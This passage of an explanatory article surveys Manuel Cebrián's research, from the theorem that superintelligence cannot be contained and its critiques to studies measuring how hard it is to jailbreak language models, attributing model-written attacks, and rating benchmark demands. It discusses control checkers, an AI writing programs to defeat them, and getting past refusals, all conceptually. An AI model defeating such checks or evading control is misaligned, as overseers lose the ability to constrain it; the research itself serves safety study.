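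Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate methods could check programs for harm, a point most of the press coverage missed. Programmers already check software every day, even though no method works for all of it. At best, they write, we would have to accept an error rate that could be as small as we like but never zero. They add that we already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and nothing terrible has happened. They doubt that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence, though their theorem does not prove that it would not.

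### What the press release said, and what Cebrián said

The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, went much further, announcing that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". The theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and sorts every program correctly. It has no bearing on whether people could restrict a machine's access to the world or give it good goals, both of which the release counts as forms of control. The paper discusses weaknesses of these methods, drawing on Bostrom and others, but proves nothing about the methods. Further down, the release says more accurately that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm. Fernández Anta's institute published much the same text on 13 January 2021 as *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*.

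Rahwan said in the release that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, leaving people unable to tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the AI. This would make the algorithm useless, but not necessarily dangerous. If the AI needs the algorithm's approval before it can act, it will be unable to act if the algorithm never produces a result.

Cebrián's own comment was more cautious than the headline. He said that a superintelligent machine that controls the world "sounds like science fiction", but that some machines already perform important tasks "without programmers fully understanding how they learned it". He asked whether this could at some point become uncontrollable and dangerous for humanity, but did not answer. He was worried about systems that learn things their makers can't explain, which is a major theme of *Machine behaviour*. This differs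 from the concern in the proof, where the program HaltHarm is a few lines long and its author understands every one of them.

Alfonseca was even more cautious, telling Synced for *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all". He thought the same would be true of an AI that only matched people across many fields, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. He added that the theorem will remain a theoretical exercise if nobody ever builds such machines.

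### The reply from Cambridge

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) worried that readers would conclude that research on AI safety was pointless. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), dated 25 February, accepts that no procedure can check every program. It objects that engineers never need to check every program, only the ones they intend to run. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but this has never stopped anyone from proving Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have even formally verified an operating system. (The reply thanks José Hernández-Orallo, who later became one of Cebrián's closest collaborators.)

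CSER also challenges the added assumption, arguing that even if a powerful AI could in principle run any program, its designers could build it not to run arbitrary ones and could write its code so that it is easier to check. People can also carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they choose what to do for reasons and are not unpredictable in principle. CSER doesn't claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict in practice, and calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

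Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this in the paper. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used for scheduling trains. They say such programs could not handle the problems we most want solved, like epidemics, poverty or climate change, because a machine that helps with these must take in the state of the world and be written in a language that can express any computation.

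This is the main disagreement, and the theorem doesn't settle it. The point about the language is weak, because programmers also use such languages to write simple programs that are easy to verify. The point about the world is stronger, because proving that a program meets its specification does little to rule out harm if nobody can specify what the program will do to an economy or an epidemic. But this difficulty would remain even if the halting problem had a solution, so it doesn't support the claim that containment is impossible because of limits on computability.

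### A checker that errs on the safe side

The theorem also leaves open a simpler option, which is to let the checker be wrong in one direction only. Suppose it runs each program in isolation for up to a million steps and approves only those that finish within the limit without doing harm. Given HaltHarm, it sees the harm and refuses, or it runs out of time and refuses. Some of the refused programs would have been perfectly safe, including every version of HaltHarm in which T runs forever. But the checker always gives an answer and never approves a harmful program. (This takes for granted, as the paper does, that a test in isolation can show what the program would do in the world.)

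Pérez-Acle worked out how much such a cautious checker can achieve. If a program must never perform a certain action, anyone can confirm a violation by running the program until it performs that action. Safety is harder to confirm, because a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may break the rule on the next. He proved that any set of rules that approves only safe programs must fail to approve some safe ones. If the rules take up n bits, they fail to approve some safe program about n bits long, so adding rules helps but can never cover every safe program. A time limit makes every question decidable, but a checker that is always right must then run for nearly the whole limit on some programs.

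Other rules are even harder to check. If a program must never reveal a secret, or must eventually answer every request, no method can confirm every case of compliance or every case of violation.

Pérez-Acle's solution is to require specific verdicts on only some programs. The people in charge decide which programs the checker must approve and which it must refuse, and it can do either with the rest. The checker then doesn't have to be perfect, as long as some checkable list includes every program in the first group and none in the second. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the troublesome cases are mostly programs designed to defeat the checker. A superintelligence might write such programs itself, which makes the finding less reassuring, but a cautious checker would refuse those too.

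His setting is an AI assistant that writes programs and submits them for approval, as many language models now do. CSER observed in 2021 that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That is still true, but people now have to vet a great deal of code they did not design, so the paper's focus on arbitrary programs looks less artificial than it did then.

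### Building in safety, and keeping it

Other researchers have pursued CSER's idea of designing AI to be checkable. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues agree that nobody can test an arbitrary AI for alignment, meaning whether its outputs are acceptable given its inputs. But they show that one can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by starting with parts proven to be aligned and combining them in ways that preserve alignment.

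In the simplest design by Melo and colleagues, a second program checks each of the AI's outputs and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. This works for any model that is certain to halt, which includes an ordinary neural network because each layer does a fixed amount of computation. The guarantee can fail when the network runs in a loop as an agent, so they would add a step counter that eventually forces it to stop. They admit that the hard part is checking the outputs. Their proof assumes that someone has already written a program that can recognise a bad output, just as the containment paper assumes that someone has already defined harm.

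Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such a guarantee covers only the system in its current form, while a general AI might rewrite itself. He proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Having a second general AI supervise the first would not help, because someone would have to verify the supervisor. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

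The theorem holds, but the conclusion goes too far, for much the same reason as in the 2021 paper. If the system can make only approved changes, nobody has to predict the effect of every possible one. Its designers could, for example, let it rewrite everything except the filter, or accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. Its behaviour could then keep changing within safe limits, although the restrictions would also block some safe, useful changes.

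## Back in Madrid: measuring the risks of language models, 2021–2026

Cebrián returned to Madrid in the early 2020s as a María Zambrano distinguished researcher in the statistics department of Universidad Carlos III. Around 2024 he moved to the Centre for Automation and Robotics, which CSIC runs with the Technical University of Madrid. One of his colleagues there, Rodolfo Haber, had been his teacher.

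In 2020, while still in Berlin, Cebrián was appointed to the Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, which advised the Spanish government. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and Cambridge, writes on the Online Tribute page that Cebrián "wasn't comfortable with these things". But through a fellow council member, Emilia Gómez, he visited the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Seville in 2023, and he soon proposed a project there on AI risk and collective intelligence.

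Hernández-Orallo met him the same year at an event in Madrid where both were speaking. They had both used Kolmogorov complexity in their doctoral theses, and they talked for hours on the first evening. Cebrián then asked to join Hernández-Orallo's team in Valencia, and one of their first papers together used Kolmogorov complexity in a new way.

### How much effort does a harmful answer take?

Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get round the refusals. The danger depends partly on how hard this is. In *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024; journal version in *EPJ Data Science*, 2025), Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo proposed a way to measure this difficulty. Conversational complexity is the Kolmogorov complexity of everything the user writes, with each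 message measured relative to the conversation before it.

Nobody can compute this exactly, so they estimated it with a language model, LLaMA-2. The model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability p, and a good compressor can store that word in about −log₂ p bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The estimate is the total number of bits for all the user's words.

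Burden and colleagues compared three conversations that lead to the same harmful answer. The user tells a long invented story in the first, types a short string of apparently random characters in the second, and sends two plain messages in the third. An ordinary compressor, like those in Cebrián's thesis, reduces the user's side to 1,480 bits for the story, 128 for the string and 408 for the plain messages, so the string looks simplest. Measured with LLaMA-2, the figures are 352, 134 and 115 bits, so the plain messages look simplest, which is closer to what a person would find easy.

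The important number for safety is the complexity of the simplest conversation that gets a particular harmful answer. The lower it is, the more easily someone could stumble on the answer. Nobody can try every conversation, so recorded attempts give only an upper limit on this minimum.

Burden and colleagues used about 40,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers from models made by Anthropic. They compared the most harmful fifth with the most harmless fifth. The harmful conversations tended to be longer and more complex, but the two groups overlapped a lot. They then trained a program to distinguish the groups using only length and complexity. The scores below (AUROC) are the chance that the program ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

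| Model tested | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 1,401 | 361 | 0.818 |
| Context distillation | 6,211 | 1,385 | 0.737 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 158 | 3,580 | 0.622 |
| Rejection sampling (filtering out bad answers) | 22 | 2,467 | 0.455 |

In November 2025 Cebrián visited Hernández-Orallo in Cambridge. They had meant to work out why "a great idea, conversational complexity, led to disappointing experimental results", as Hernández-Orallo put it, but they talked about Newton, Darwin and their next project instead. He doesn't say which results he meant, but several in the paper could fit. The predictor did best on the model without safety training, where a warning is least needed because most of the conversations are harmful anyway. On the model trained with human feedback, its probabilities were slightly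 less accurate than if it had given every conversation the average risk. The last row includes only 22 harmful cases, so we can conclude very little from it.

Complexity also had a correlation of 0.949 with length, so simply counting characters would have given nearly the same ranking on this data. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo and Castro Fernandez, 2025) examined more than two million real conversations and found that attempts to get past safeguards were not significantly more complex than ordinary chats.

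This makes the measure a poor way to detect harmful conversations, but it doesn't refute the original idea, which was about the easiest route to harm rather than the typical one. The models in the study are also long out of date, so its results don't show how easily current models can be led to produce harmful output.

### Tracing a text to a model

If someone uses a language model to write disinformation or run a cyberattack, investigators may want to know which model it was. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, argue that investigators often can't tell from the text. They apply a classic result from theoretical computer science to AI, as in the containment paper, which Abeliuk also co-wrote.

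The classic result here comes from E. M. Gold's 1967 work on learning a language from examples. Cebrián and his co-authors treat a model as the set of all texts it can produce. An investigator sees these texts one at a time, in any order, and every text eventually appears. After each text, he names which model he thinks produced them. The model is identifiable if, from some point on, he always names the right one.

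This is possible when the suspects are a fixed list of models that can write different things. Suppose model A can write everything that model B can, and more. The investigator names B until he sees a text that B could not have written, then switches to A.

The investigation can fail if the list of suspects is endless. Suppose one suspect writes strings of any length and, for every number k, another never writes one longer than k characters. However long the strings so far, the investigator can't know whether a longer one is coming. The three researchers think fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, creates something like this endless list.

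Real language models, however, can produce almost any text and differ mainly in how often they produce each one. For this case, the paper proves a new theorem using only two suspects. Both write strings of the letter x, of every length, but the first writes strings of even length half of the time and the second only a sixth. If the investigator sees each string once, in order of length, the evidence is identical whichever model wrote it, so no method can always find the right one.

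The theorem is correct, but it depends on hiding how often each model produces each string. If 100 strings were collected from each model as it produced them, about 50 from the first and 17 from the second would have even length, an easy difference to spot. Cebrián and colleagues acknowledge that random samples would eventually distinguish the models. They call their setting the most favourable one for defenders because it provides unlimited data, but it isn't, since it lets an opponent remove some of the best evidence. The result shows that an investigator cannot be certain when an opponent controls which texts the investigator sees, but good statistical guesses remain possible in other cases.

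Their practical arguments don't need the theorem. Investigators may have only one short text to work with, and the list of suspects is growing fast. From a Stanford catalogue of 359 models and 112 datasets, they calculated that fine-tuning each open model on at most one dataset would give more than 30,000 variants by 2025, with the number doubling about every six months. (These are variants that somebody could make, and most of them probably don't exist.)

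Computing power matters less than they suggest, at least for a single case. By their own estimate, the supercomputer Frontier could, in ideal conditions, compare one text of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with every known model in 1.3 seconds. It would need about 200 years to check everything Americans generate in a year.

In the paper, Cebrián and his co-authors also warn that the EU's AI Act and similar rules assume that authorities can find out which model produced a text. They would rather build in traceability beforehand, with watermarks, cryptographic signatures and usage logs, and restrict the release of powerful models. They admit that attackers may remove watermarks, and that allowing only a handful of models would conflict with open innovation.

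### Whose reports get attention

The Seville project dealt with a different problem, how regulators should respond when they receive more reports of AI trouble than they can handle. The OECD's incident monitor counted about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 by late 2023. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated a supervisor who has to choose which reports to handle.

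Each month the simulated supervisor receives, on average, 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised crowdsourcing (such as public contests to find flaws) and 5 from experts. Each report takes some amount of work to handle and has a potential damage d and an accessibility a, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how easily people could run into the problem or exploit it. The report's priority is log(1 + ad). The supervisor can handle only half the usual workload.

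The researchers ran each of four policies 100 times, over 15 simulated months. The average potential damage of the reports that the supervisor handled was:

- first come, first served: 181
- random order: 205
- highest priority first: 559
- priority balanced against variety in the types of risk: 458

Under the first two policies, most of the reports the supervisor handles come from users. Privacy and misinformation are the most common subjects, and experts' warnings about alignment or long-term effects on society get little attention. The other two policies shift attention towards experts and crowdsourcing and away from ordinary users. In this model only users report bad user experience and failures of content moderation, so those problems are neglected most. Aiming for variety reduces this neglect but doesn't end it.

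The researchers then added incentives. People send more reports when theirs get attention and fewer when they are ignored. Handling a type of problem makes it rarer, but it comes back if the supervisor ignores it. Over time, experts reported more and everyone else reported less. Security and alignment problems declined while the users' problems returned, and by then fewer users were reporting them.

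Much of the tilt towards experts comes from the simulation's assumptions. The damage in expert reports is drawn from a distribution with five times the scale of the one for users, and with more extreme cases. This doesn't guarantee the outcome, because expert reports also cost more to handle and concern less accessible problems. But the simulation can't establish whether experts actually find more damaging problems.

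The check on real data doesn't settle this either. Cebrian and colleagues took 152,296 ChatGPT conversations that had been flagged as toxic and used automatic toxicity scores to estimate the damage. The priority policy dealt with the worst cases first, as designed. But the conversations weren't reports from users, crowds and experts, so they can't show whose reports a real supervisor would neglect. They also come from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken.

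The advice to regulators is still sensible. The three want supervisors to consider users' reports, and they worry that the AI Act's focus on high-risk systems could draw expert attention, and then resources, away from everything else.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Cebrián's last major paper was about testing AI models. Developers usually describe a model by its average score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions. But nobody can work out from an average of 80% which questions the model will get wrong, or how it will do on another test. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, started by rating the questions. The *Nature* version has 26 authors, including Cebrián, and Hernández-Orallo was the corresponding author of the preprint. Cambridge led the study, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's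 *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

The ratings cover 18 demands. Eleven are abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each demand has a scale from 0 to 5 or more, with written descriptions and examples for every level. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved without her seeing might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with numbers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

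This approach is almost the reverse of the compression method in Cebrián's thesis, because people choose the features in advance, which lets them understand the answer.

To build a model's ability profile, Zhou and colleagues take one demand at a time:

1. At each level of that demand, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher.
2. They plot how often the model answers correctly at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve.
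3. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Filling the test with copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's share of correct answers to below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

A profile also helps explain failures. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. The same ratings show that some benchmarks don't measure what their makers say they do. One civil service exam that was supposed to test logical reasoning turned out to require a good deal of almost every other ability.

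To predict each model's success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, rather than comparing profiles directly. On the AUROC scale described above, this method averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model they trained to predict success from the text of the questions did as well on familiar ones (0.84) but slightly worse on new tasks (0.79). It took 300 hours on a graphics chip, while the rating-based method took four seconds on a laptop processor.

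Microsoft Research's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* version, reports a higher figure, about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the preprint, predictions for GPT-4o score 0.88 on familiar questions and 0.85 on new tasks, but these scores measure ranking, not the percentage of correct predictions. The averages are a better guide to how well the method works, and the drop to 0.75 shows that predictions are least reliable where the test is least familiar.

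Newer models have overtaken all 15 in the preprint, including the best, OpenAI's o1. The findings about those 15 are therefore mostly of historical interest. One such finding, based on only about 300 questions, was that training models to reason step by step also helped them answer questions about other people's minds. The scales have no upper limit, but o1 and the other leading models already got many level-5 questions right, so measuring today's models would require harder questions.

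Two shorter papers from 2025 also looked at how people test AI. Apple researchers had used puzzles to argue that "reasoning" models break down as problems get harder. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), with Cebrián as last author, found that the models' failures on one puzzle came from versions that have no solution. On another, the Towers of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, though those models too are now out of date. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025), written with Tomomi Kito, Cebrián's host at Waseda, describes how a few benchmarks hold most of the influence even as more countries and organisations build models. This makes results easier to compare, but the most popular benchmarks become less informative as scores approach the maximum.

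### Death and tributes

Cebrián died on 31 March 2026, aged 45. *Nature* published the general-scales paper the next day. The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), carries the dedication "To Manuel Cebrian, in memoriam."

Several memorial tributes on the Online Tribute page describe specific ways Cebrián influenced his colleagues. Talal Rahwan, Iyad's brother, traces his own move into computational social science to conversations with Cebrián at a conference in Zaragoza in 2015. Pascal Van Hentenryck, who had recruited Cebrián in Melbourne, says that Cebrián introduced him to the field, and they later wrote papers on social influence together. Petter Holme, who worked with Cebrián on five projects, says that many of Cebrián's insights still drive his research. Hernández-Orallo had thought of computers only as a way to model society, but learned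 from Cebrián to see society itself as a computation.

Iñaki Dellibarda, the first author of the puzzle paper, had prepared an hour-long presentation on language models for their first meeting. Cebrián spent the hour asking Dellibarda what interested him and what he wanted to do with his life. Cebrián later told him that he was satisfied with his own career and now wanted to help younger researchers with theirs.
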